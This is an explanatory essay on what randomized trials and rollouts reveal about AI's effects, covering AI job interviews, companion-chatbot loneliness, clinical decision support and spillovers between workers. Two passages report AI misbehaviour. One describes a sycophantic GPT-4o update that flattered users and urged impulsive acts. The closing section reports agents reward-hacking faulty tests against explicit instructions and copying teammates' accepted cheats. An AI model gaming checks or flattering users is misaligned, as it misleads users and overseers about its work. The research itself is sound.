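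Wiles and Horton think the AI also made some serious employers' posts worse. The AI-written posts were more generic. An employer who would have asked for four years of experience with a particular programming language might instead ask for an experienced software engineer and get applicants who didn't fit. If this happened often, some of the extra posts must have led to hires, because the total number of hires did not fall. The totals alone don't show how much each explanation contributed.

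The AI saved employers effort but left jobseekers worse off. In the 2024 version, posts by employers with access to the AI received 106,565 more applications than the control group's posts, but this did not lead to more jobs. Wiles and Horton now estimate that jobseekers lost six times as much per post as employers saved. Before the AI, employers had usually put time into long, detailed posts, so applicants could use length as a rough guide to how serious an employer was. The AI made all posts about the same length, and the posts that employers had spent least time on attracted more applicants. Wiles suggests charging employers a small fee, perhaps ten cents or a dollar, to use the AI, so that people with no real interest in hiring stop posting.

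This trial used GPT-3.5 Turbo. A better model might ask the employer for the missing details and write less generic posts, but it wouldn't deter employers who don't intend to hire.

### What these trials leave out

The trials are good for comparing decisions about similar applicants. In the Philippines, the same recruiters judged applicants from both groups, so Jabarian and Henkel could check whether a few recruiters who favored the AI produced the result. Among 61 recruiters who had assessed at least 25 applicants from each group, 69 percent made offers to the AI's interviewees more often than to their own.

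However, researchers usually lose track of applicants once they leave the hiring process. More than 90 percent of PSG's applicants got no offer. Some may have soon found better jobs elsewhere, and others may have stayed unemployed, but a recruiter's records don't include either outcome.

Van Inwegen and colleagues could not measure whether the jobseekers with better résumés took work from other people. They expect this effect to be small, and perhaps even welcome if it mostly affects established freelancers, because newcomers find it hard to get a first job. But the control group also consisted of newcomers. If some of the extra jobs would otherwise have gone to them, the 8 percent gap overstates how much the software increased hiring.

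PSG's lottery assigned interviewers to people who had already applied, so it also couldn't show whether AI interviews deter people from applying. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes a field experiment that varied what 4,562 jobseekers were told about how a service would match them with employers. Participation was about a quarter lower when the service disclosed that it used AI than when it said that people did the matching or didn't say who did. If AI interviews become well known, different people may apply, and the 12 percent gain in offers may not carry over to them.

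The interview trial also left the hiring decision to people, but many employers now hand more of it to algorithms. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes how applicants increasingly record answers to set questions online, without an interviewer, and algorithms assess the recordings. PSG's results don't apply to systems that score or reject applicants on their own.

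### How to test for discrimination

An average gain can hide a loss for one group. PSG's offer rate rose from 8.7 to 9.7 percent, and 60 percent of its applicants were women. If, hypothetically, the rate had risen to 12.2 percent for men and fallen to 8.0 percent for women, the overall rate would still be 9.7 percent. A fairness test therefore has to compare the AI and the human process separately for each group.

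This takes a lot of people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of d in a group's offer rate p, a trial needs roughly this many members of the group with the AI, and as many again without it:

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

With an offer rate of 9 percent, detecting a change of one percentage point takes 16 × 0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 0.01², or about 13,000 people in each group, which is nearly as many as PSG's whole control group. Detecting a three-point change takes about 1,500. If an ethnic minority made up 5 percent of the applicants in PSG's trial and had a similar offer rate, the interval for the effect on them would be about 2.5 points either way. Their offer rate could fall by a quarter, and the trial might still not distinguish the fall from chance.

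Showing that AI affects two groups differently is even harder. If the groups are equally large, the difference between the two effects has twice the standard error of the average effect, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many people.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* reports two field experiments that compared men and women in technology recruitment. Using AI changed the mix of likely hires, and in some cases it more than doubled women's share of the top applicants. This doesn't show which process was fairer, because the human process may have overlooked strong women or the AI may have overrated weaker ones. Only the women's later performance could show which happened.

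Even later performance can mislead researchers who look only at the people who got the job. Suppose an employer hires everyone with at least a 60 percent chance of staying for a year. Most of the women above this cutoff have a 90 percent chance, and most of the men have a 65 percent chance. The women hired will stay longer on average, which makes it look as if the employer was harder on women, even though the cutoff was the same for everyone. To find the cutoff, researchers need to know how borderline applicants from each group performed, including those the employer would normally have rejected.

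To learn how rejected applicants would have performed, an employer could randomly choose some applicants just below the bar and hire them anyway. This would be the most direct test, but the employer would have to accept some bad hires. Differences between recruiters allow a less direct test without these extra hires. PSG's scheduling system rotates applicants among recruiters, and some recruiters make offers far more often than others. The people hired only by lenient recruiters are roughly those strict recruiters would have rejected, so their later performance shows whether the strict recruiters were right. Because PSG's recruiters work in different places and fill different jobs, the comparison should be made within one site.

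A lottery between a human and an AI interviewer works in the same way. The AI interview led 10 more people per 1,000 applicants to start a job, and about 8 of those 10 stayed for a month. Researchers could repeat this calculation separately for men and women. If the extra women stayed more often than the extra men, the human process had probably been holding women to a higher standard. The calculation assumes that anyone who would have got a job after a human interview would also have got one after an AI interview, which is the monotonicity assumption from the first section. It also needs a very large trial, since it depends on a few extra hires in each group.

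Researchers can also randomize the applicant's apparent identity instead of the tool. In a traditional audit study, they send employers made-up applications that differ only in, say, the name, and count who gets a reply. Van Inwegen and colleagues object that this deceives employers, wastes their time and measures only the first step towards a job. The first two objections mostly disappear when software reads the applications, because a company can run the same résumé through its own system under many names. This shows whether the system reacts to the name, but not whether it penalizes something more common in one group, such as a career break to look after children, or how recruiters use the scores. A lottery among real applicants covers the whole process but can't show which part caused a gap.

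Measures of performance can be biased. If supervisors rate women lower for the same work, a fair hiring system will appear to select women who perform poorly. Retention depends less directly on supervisors' opinions, but it can be biased as well, because people leave jobs where they are treated badly.

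## Which harms can a rollout detect?

A randomized rollout can detect a harm that happens often enough to show up during the experiment, is measured, appears before the control group gets the tool, and falls on the users themselves. The lower exam scores of the Turkish students who practised with GPT Base met all four conditions, but many of the harms people fear from AI do not.

| Harm | Frequent? | Measured in an ordinary rollout? | Quick to appear? | Borne by users? |
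|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to a chatbot | Yes | Only if researchers add surveys | Partly, over weeks | Yes |
| Flattery that misleads users | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Mostly |
| Errors by clinicians who use AI | Yes | Only if doctors review the notes | Yes | No, by their patients |
| Mental health crises linked to a chatbot | No | Rarely | Varies | Mostly |
| Fraud or attacks committed with AI | No | No | Varies | No |

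### Emotional reliance on chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the results of a four-week trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The 981 adults in the trial talked to ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. Researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything the person liked). Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

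People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. But the study did not randomize how long people talked. Daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot for longer. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes part of this problem. The adjustment does not account for changes during the study, such as a breakup in the second week that might make someone both lonelier and more inclined to chat. The link between heavy use and loneliness is therefore a correlation, as Fang and colleagues also describe it.

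Time spent also complicates the comparisons between randomly assigned groups. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people with text 4.4, but the main analysis holds daily time constant. At six minutes a day, it therefore compares typical users of the expressive voice with unusually keen text users. The analysis found slightly less loneliness and dependence with voice, but this may partly reflect differences between the people compared. Comparing whole groups, regardless of how long people talked, would have avoided the problem.

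The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly across the groups, but the season or the holidays could have caused either change. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the missing group as something to fix and warns that 28 days may be too short to see changes in well-being. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial with such a group, which played online word games while other participants chatted with Replika, a companion chatbot.

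Some later results do come from random assignment. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared whom the 981 participants wanted to talk to about personal matters before and after the four weeks. Preferences moved towards AI and away from people, but only among those whose conversations were personal. In the first analysis, however, personal conversations had lowered emotional dependence scores compared with open-ended ones. Personal conversations can therefore look risky or protective, depending on which outcome researchers measure.

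In two other experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss a recent emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a stranger. Afterwards, 70 percent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 46 percent of those who had talked to a stranger. The researchers excluded some people after assignment, for reasons such as sending too few messages, and they excluded about twice as large a share of the stranger group. Even if every excluded person in the AI group had preferred a stranger and every excluded person in the stranger group had preferred an AI, the share choosing AI would still have been about 4 percentage points higher in the AI group. The experiments don't show that people would choose AI over a friend.

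The most detailed evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which randomized how strongly a chatbot tried to befriend its users. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity along one direction to make it warmer or colder by a measured amount. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions every weekday. In the first conversation, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Yet users of the friendlier versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were keener to seek AI companionship in future.

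In a study by Kirk and colleagues, four weeks with a friendlier chatbot made no detectable difference to emotional health. The interval runs from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, which rules out all but a tiny average effect. To look for harm to a minority, the researchers counted the people who grew sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependency. The friendlier versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people. This evidence is weaker than the finding on average health because the researchers tested only for an increase, the pattern is not a clinical diagnosis, and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot.

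Trials can find benefits too. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports slightly less loneliness and a slightly stronger sense of belonging among students who had an app designed to support well-being. Most evidence over longer periods is not randomized. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, but only 439 of them answered again about a year later.

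### A flattering model that users liked

Companies usually try out a new chatbot version with an A/B test, a randomized experiment in which some users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. OpenAI ran such a test before it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the company's automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

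The new version of GPT‑4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI rolled it out on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's A/B test made a harmful change look like an improvement because of what it measured. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. These mostly measure approval, and people tend to approve of flattery. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the random assignment failed, and including more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

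The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in training. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. If a company trains a model to win approval, measuring approval cannot show that the training has gone too far.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report a three-week trial in which 1,364 Americans discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Users of the flattering chatbot felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful. They also rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot. This difference is small, and the researchers preregistered the outcome only as exploratory.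 Time spent with other people did not change.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. A company that followed its users' choices would pick the flattering version, which left people in the longer trial slightly less satisfied with their social lives. Short tests add to the problem because they miss how the appeal of a friendly chatbot fades, as it did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

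A slower rollout in random order would have exposed fewer people and kept a control group for longer. It would still have missed the flattery unless OpenAI had measured it, for example by checking how often each version agreed with users who were wrong. OpenAI said afterwards that it would test for sycophancy before launches and would block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let some users opt in to early versions. Volunteers can report problems that nobody thought to measure, but they aren't a random sample.

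### Clinical errors and patients' health

A medical error harms the patient rather than the clinician using an AI tool. A rollout can still detect this harm because researchers know which clinician each patient saw and whether that clinician had the tool. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, used this link when it tested AI Consult, a GPT-4o tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit. The tool shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician must acknowledge a red one before continuing.

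Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), a team from Penda and OpenAI, analysed 39,849 visits in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know the study involved an AI tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7 to 24 percent) and 13 percent fewer treatment errors (interval 7 to 18 percent).

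The study could detect these effects because errors were very common. The published figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI, and a diagnostic error in about a third. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about errors, and agreed only somewhat more often than they would by chance. Random disagreement makes a real effect harder to see, but it would not create a false one. A bigger concern is that the physicians saw only the written record, so the care could look better than it was if the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes.

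In the first month, clinicians often ignored the red alerts, and the 4 percent fall in treatment errors was not statistically significant. Penda then coached its staff and showed them how they compared with colleagues. By the end, about 20 percent of visits in the AI group finished with an unresolved red alert, compared with 40 percent in the control group, where the tool recorded alerts without showing them to clinicians.

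Fewer errors should mean healthier patients, but this is harder to show. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of the patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60 percent of patients had no follow-up data. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a later trial at Penda with 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. ReachMD, a medical news site, reports a failure rate of 2.2 percent with the tool and 2.0 percent without it. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that clinical decisions improved but patients' short-term outcomes did not change significantly.

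The trial was too small to settle whether patients benefit. If the tool reduced treatment failures by 13 percent, as it did treatment errors, failures would fall from 2.0 to about 1.74 percent. Detecting that drop would take about 46,000 patients per group, according to the sample-size formula from the section on hiring, and the trial had about 5,000. A rough interval for the difference runs from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with the tool to 0.8 more, and it would be wider if it accounted for each clinician treating many patients.

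Some benefits may also appear only after the 14 days. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard an unusual sound in a baby's heart and says she would have missed the problem without the tool. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. A trial that counts treatment failures over two weeks would probably not measure the benefit of finding such a defect.

### Harms too rare for a trial

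Some of the most serious harms from chatbots, such as a user's suicide, are too rare to show up in any of these trials. The number of people needed in each group follows from the rate of the harm without the tool, p₁, and the rate with it, p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of finding the effect if it exists. If a tool raises the rate of some harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the trial needs 7.84 × 0.0003 ÷ 0.0001², or about 235,000 people in each group.

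In a trial of this size, we would expect about 24 cases in the control group and 47 in the group with the tool. The difference is about 24, and its standard error is the square root of the total number of cases, √71, or about 8.4. The difference is therefore 2.8 standard errors, which is the 1.96 + 0.84 in the formula. The number of cases limits the trial, so each tenfold drop in the rate requires about ten times as many people.

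| Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2.4 million |

These figures are for a trial in which everyone who gets access uses the tool. If only 40 percent do, the rate in the group with access rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1.4 instead of 2, and the trial needs about 1.2 million people in each group.

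A trial can find no cases of a harm that would still affect many people after a full release. If the true rate of a harm is r, the chance that none of 10,000 users experience it is (1 − r)^10,000. This chance is 5 percent when r is about 3 in 10,000, so a trial with no cases is still compatible with rates up to about that level. In general, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of people in the trial. Among 500 million users, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 150,000 people harmed.

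The same rule applies to Penda's safety checks. Before the study, Penda's staff reviewed 100 cases from an earlier version of the tool and found no unsafe advice, which is compatible with unsafe advice in up to about 3 percent of cases. During the study, clinicians had the tool for 20,589 visits, and safety reports included no case in which its advice actively caused harm. The upper limit for such harm is about 1.5 in 10,000 visits, or about 58 visits a year if the tool covered all 400,000 of Penda's annual visits. This assumes that staff noticed and reported every case.

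Penda also reviewed each report of harm and asked whether the tool could have caused or prevented it. This kind of review does not require a large sample, but it works only when a reviewer can trace the harm to a particular piece of advice. If a patient receives bad advice and then gets worse, a doctor can often judge whether the two are connected. It's much harder to judge whether a chatbot contributed to someone's depression, which can have many causes, and comparing large groups may be the only way to find out.

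The largest AI companies could run such a comparison. Two groups of 235,000 people would be less than 0.1 percent of the users ChatGPT had in April 2025. But chat logs don't reliably record whether a user later ended up in hospital, so a company would need health records or follow-up surveys. It would also have to decide beforehand how many cases should make it stop the comparison.

### Victims and attackers outside the experiment

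Suppose a company gives a chatbot to a random half of the people who ask for it, and one recipient uses it to write more convincing scam messages. He gets more done and rates the tool highly, which raises its measured benefit. The people he cheats are in neither group, and nobody records their losses. Researchers cannot fix this by recruiting scammers or terrorists, who will not volunteer.

Human uplift studies provide a partial substitute. Researchers recruit law-abiding people, such as students or professionals, and set them safe tasks that need some of the same skills as an attack. They randomly choose some participants to receive an AI model, while the others typically have only the internet. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews examined misuse.

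Active Site's biology trial, which reported results in 2026, is one of the largest on this question. According to METR, 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on basic molecular biology lab tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The AI helped a little with individual steps but had no significant effect on whether people completed the core tasks from start to finish, a result most experts and skilled forecasters had not expected. Shortly before the trial, an OpenAI model had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but a high test score did not translate directly into practical help for beginners.

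The result is only partly reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models. If 5 percent of people would succeed without AI, for example, about 150 participants are enough to detect a rise to 20 percent, but detecting a rise to 10 percent would take more than 850. A trial of this size could therefore easily miss a doubling. Forty percent of the participants never uploaded an image to the AI, though a photo could have helped it identify what was going wrong. More practised users might get more help.

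The trial also took longer than AI companies' release schedules allow. The companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its launch, and they released four new frontier models while the trial was running. Preparing the trial took a team of four more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark. The researcher who describes the trial for METR thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money.

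The researcher proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests done before each release can be trusted. This makes sense if a company can strengthen a model's safeguards after release. But if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy, and a worrying result six months later comes too late to strengthen the safeguards on those copies. For the same reason, the researcher advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them.

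The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed raised further doubts about what these studies can show. A study has to pick one route to an attack, and finding that a model doesn't help on that route doesn't rule out help on another. Participants standing in for attackers also have different motives from real ones. Decision-makers often want to know how much a model will help people after several years of practice, but a study measures how much it helps them now. The samples are often small, with a median of 110 people. If half of the control group completes a task, a study of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more.

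Outsiders often can't judge the evidence either. Three of the 16 studies were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee complained that the reports companies release with their models may not even say whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

One interviewee argued that phased rollouts could supply much more evidence at little extra cost. Even without random assignment, the groups that get access at different times may be comparable if capacity or geography determines the order. Researchers would study real users instead of recruiting stand-ins. This would help in fields such as law, where one interviewee had used students because practising lawyers' time cost too much. Each new release could also provide another comparison, whereas repeating a laboratory study with a newer model means recruiting new participants.

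Phased rollouts are less useful for detecting misuse. The company doesn't know which of its users intend harm, and it would be reckless to give a dangerous capability to a random half of them to find out. It could compare how many accounts it catches breaking its rules in each wave. But a higher count could mean either more attempts or better detection, and the count would leave out anyone the company failed to notice.

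## What happens when one person's access affects another?

The scam victims in the previous section were outside the experiment. Spillovers can also reach participants who do not have the tool, and the trial can then produce a wrong estimate of what the tool would be worth if everyone had it.

Randomized trials usually assume no interference, meaning that each person's outcome depends only on her own access. In an office of 20 people, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to hand out access, and each person could in principle produce a different amount under each one. The assumption reduces each person's possible outcomes to the two potential outcomes from the first section, one with the tool and one without.

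### Two offices with the same result

Suppose two offices each give an AI tool to a random half of their staff. In both, each person produces 100 units a week when nobody has the tool, and having it adds 10 units to a person's own output. In the first office, people share tips, so everyone's output also rises with s, the share of staff who have the tool. In the second, people compete for the same customers, so everyone's output falls as s rises. D is 1 for a person with the tool and 0 for a person without it.

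First office: output = 100 + 10·D + 6·s

Second office: output = 100 + 10·D − 8·s

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| People with the tool, when half have it | 113 | 106 |
| People without it, when half have it | 103 | 96 |
| Gap in the trial | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone, when all have it | 116 | 102 |
| Everyone, when nobody has it | 100 | 100 |
| Gain from full deployment | 16 | 2 |

Both trials give an estimate of 10 because the last term is the same for both groups in an office and drops out when we subtract. Adding more staff would only make that estimate more precise. It correctly estimates what a person gains from her own access, but a manager deciding whether to buy the tool for everyone needs the effect of giving everyone access, which is 16 in the first office and 2 in the second. If a licence costs as much as 5 units of output are worth, a manager relying on either trial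 would buy the tool, and the second office would lose money.

Difference-in-differences also gives 10, because in the first office people with the tool gain 13 and people without it gain 3. The control group's gain of 3 suggests a spillover, but a busy month could also have caused it.

Some spillovers change the measured gap between users and non-users. If tips in the first office helped only people without the tool, users would produce 110 and non-users 103. The trial would show a gain of 7, although full deployment would raise output by 10.

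The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected spillovers mostly where people see each other often, such as in classrooms, laboratories and workplaces. Short, tightly controlled studies have less spillover and contamination, but they resemble real work less.

### Email changed and meetings did not

Spillovers stay small when few people have the tool. In a trial at Alibaba, Ni and colleagues report that agents with and without an AI assistant received customers through the same matching system, so faster agents could have changed the control group's workload. But the trial covered only 15.6 percent of Taobao's official agents, and about half of those had the assistant. Chats handled by agents with the assistant were 1.1 percent shorter, which freed less than 0.1 percent of all agents' time, too little to affect other agents' queues much. For the same reason, the trial could not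 show how queues would change once every agent had the assistant.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader office trial with a similar limit. The trial covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A lottery gave half of them six months' access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into email, documents and video meetings. Microsoft, which employs several of the researchers, let each firm buy at most 300 licences, so users were scattered. The median worker had one close colleague with Copilot, or about 12 percent of her team.

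Access cut the time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, from an average of 11.7. People answered as many email conversations as before. Regular use, meaning use in at least half of the weeks, saved an estimated 3.6 hours a week. That figure is probably too high, because it counts any time that occasional users saved as savings from regular use.

Workers used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else, but their time in meetings did not fall. The estimated effect was about five extra minutes a week (0.08 hours), with an interval from about half a minute less to ten minutes more. This rules out an average saving of more than about half a minute a week.

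Dillon and colleagues think coordination explains the difference. A worker can change how she handles her inbox without asking anyone, but shortening a meeting requires everyone in it to agree. People with Copilot were slightly more likely to join meetings late or leave early, which they can do alone. Another possibility is that Copilot made meetings more useful and people filled the time saved with more discussion. The researchers found no change in the time spent in recurring meetings and little change in the kinds of meetings people attended, which makes this less likely.

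The explanation fits documents less well. Regular users finished documents they wrote with colleagues 25 percent faster, but there was no detectable effect on documents they wrote alone. Jointly written documents take 12 days on average, so there may simply be more time to save.

If coordination is the obstacle, Copilot should change meetings more in teams where many people have it. Dillon and colleagues compared its effects on workers with above-median and below-median shares of colleagues with licences, and found no significant differences. Even in the above-median group, only 37 percent of a worker's close colleagues had Copilot on average, so the researchers caution that they may have been unable to detect team-level effects.

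Their test also can't detect a spillover that reaches users and non-users equally. In both invented offices, the gap between people with and without the tool is 10 whether 12 or 37 percent of the staff have it. To see the spillover, the researchers would have to compare workers without Copilot in teams with many licences to those in teams with few. The lottery did not decide which teams had many licences, so those teams might differ in other ways.

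### Giving the tool to whole teams

In the first invented office, cluster randomization by team would compare teams producing 116 with teams producing 100 and show the full gain of 16. This works as long as the teams don't affect one another. In the second office, teams that compete for the same customers would still affect one another, so the lottery would have to assign whole offices or regions.

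Larger groups contain more of the spillovers but, as in the school trials, make the estimates less precise. The table shows how much precision is lost in a firm with 1,200 employees, half of whom get the tool. It uses the formula for the effective number of students from the section on education and assumes that 10 percent of the variation in output lies between groups.

| What the lottery assigns | Number of units | Smallest effect the trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting (standard deviations) |
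|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1,200 | 0.16 |
| Teams of 6 | 200 | 0.20 |
| Divisions of 100 | 12 | 0.53 |

Randomizing by small team reduces precision only a little, while randomizing by division reduces it a lot. The last figure is somewhat optimistic because the calculation works poorly with only 12 units.

Cui and colleagues report that in its 2022 Copilot trial, Microsoft assigned 616 developers individually and 1,130 in teams averaging 6.2 people, so the 1,746 developers formed about 800 independent units. A larger effect among the teams would suggest that colleagues with Copilot help each other, but the estimate for the whole trial was so imprecise that comparing the two groups would reveal little.

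Statistical power falls further when each team produces only one result. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on AI and creative decisions at a Chinese university, recruited 450 students but had only 150 teams of three, or 30 teams in each of five conditions. This gave it an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations, which is larger than any of the average effects in the education trials. If the 90 students in each condition had worked separately, it would have had the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.42. The students sat at partitioned desks and could talk only through the experiment's chat system, which kept the teams apart but is very different from ordinary office life.

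Cluster randomization also makes the effect of use harder to estimate. Suppose every member of a team in the first office gets access, 40 percent use the tool, and colleagues benefit only from actual use. Users gain 12.4 units and non-users gain 2.4, so the team gains 6.4 on average. Dividing by 0.40, as in the first section, gives 16, which is more than any user gained. The division is valid only if non-users gain nothing, but here they benefit from their colleagues' use.

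Some experiments assign both access to AI and whether people work alone or together. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did as well as pairs without it. If employees respond by consulting their colleagues less, those colleagues may lose advice and company, whether or not they have AI themselves. No pair had AI for only one partner, so the experiment can't show how one person's access affects a partner who lacks it. *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, a trial planned for July 2026 to February 2027, will vary the same two factors and also study learning.

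### Varying the share of people with access

A saturation design measures both the effect of a person's own access and the spillover. It uses two lotteries. The first decides what share of each office gets the tool, for example none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. The second picks the people within each office. If many offices followed the first office's formula, the averages would be:

| Share of the office with the tool | People with the tool | People without it |
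|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | – | 100 |
| 25 percent | 111.5 | 101.5 |
| 50 percent | 113 | 103 |
| 75 percent | 114.5 | 104.5 |
| 100 percent | 116 | – |

A person's own access adds 10 in every row, the difference between the two columns. The figures for people without the tool show the spillover, which reaches 3 when half the office has it. The gain from full deployment is 16, the bottom figure for people with the tool (116) minus the top figure for people without it (100).

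With real data, researchers can estimate all of this in one regression:

output = a + b·D + c·s + e·D·s

Here b is the effect of having the tool when almost nobody else has it, c is the spillover on people without the tool as the share who have it rises from none to all, and e is the change in the effect of having the tool over that same rise. Full deployment is worth b + c + e. In the first office these are 10, 6 and 0, so full deployment is worth 16. When tips help only people without the tool, they are 10, 6 and −6, so full deployment is worth 10.

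The design needs many offices because the spillover estimate comes from comparing offices where different shares of staff have the tool. Suppose offices' average output typically varies by 5 units for reasons unrelated to AI. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a spillover of 3 units, the sample-size formula gives 16 × 5² ÷ 3², or about 44 offices without the tool and another 44 where half the staff have it. The effect of a person's own access is much easier to detect, because people with and without the tool work in the same offices and any difference between offices affects both groups equally.

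The regression also assumes that spillovers grow steadily with the share. Meetings might stay the same until nearly everyone has Copilot and then change quickly. An experiment that stopped at 50 percent would miss that change, so the design should include some offices where everyone has the tool.

### Measuring colleagues who are not in the trial

When a firm can't vary the share of people who get access, researchers can instead measure outcomes for each participant's colleagues. Before the lottery, they list each participant's closest colleagues. Afterwards, they compare the colleagues of people who won access with those of people who did not. The lottery makes this a fair comparison, provided the researchers account for colleagues who appear on several lists.

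In a ten-person office that follows the first formula, giving the tool to one person raises the share of people who have it by 10 percentage points. She gains 10.6 units and each of her nine colleagues gains 0.6, so the office gains 16 in total. In an office that follows the second formula, she gains 9.2 and each colleague loses 0.8, so the office gains only 2. Most of the difference between these totals comes from small changes to colleagues' work, which can therefore determine whether the tool is a good investment.

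Those changes are hard to detect. In the first office, the effect on each colleague is about an eighteenth of the effect on the user, so detecting it takes roughly 300 times as many people, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect size. Companies with detailed records may still have enough data. Dillon et al. identified close colleagues from emails, meetings and shared documents, and could in principle have compared how those colleagues spent their time.

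The method works only if researchers know whom to measure. They can easily identify an AI user's teammates, but it is harder to identify a jobseeker who loses a place to someone with a better AI-written application.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

AI agents affect each other too, because they increasingly read and build on one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent cheated if, for example, its code simply returned the wrong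 answer that the faulty test expected.

Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of teammates' submitted code, which was marked as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those whose record held only honest work.

In these teams, the agents' own behaviour determined which records contained cheats. In other experiments, researchers chose what the record contained. One varied how many accepted cheats an agent saw, much as a saturation design varies the share of people who have a tool.

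| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Most of the effect came from the first cheat, so a straight line like the one in the office formulas would fit it poorly. GPT-5.6 Luna's high starting rate probably comes from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the tests would be accepted. In a separate experiment, lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

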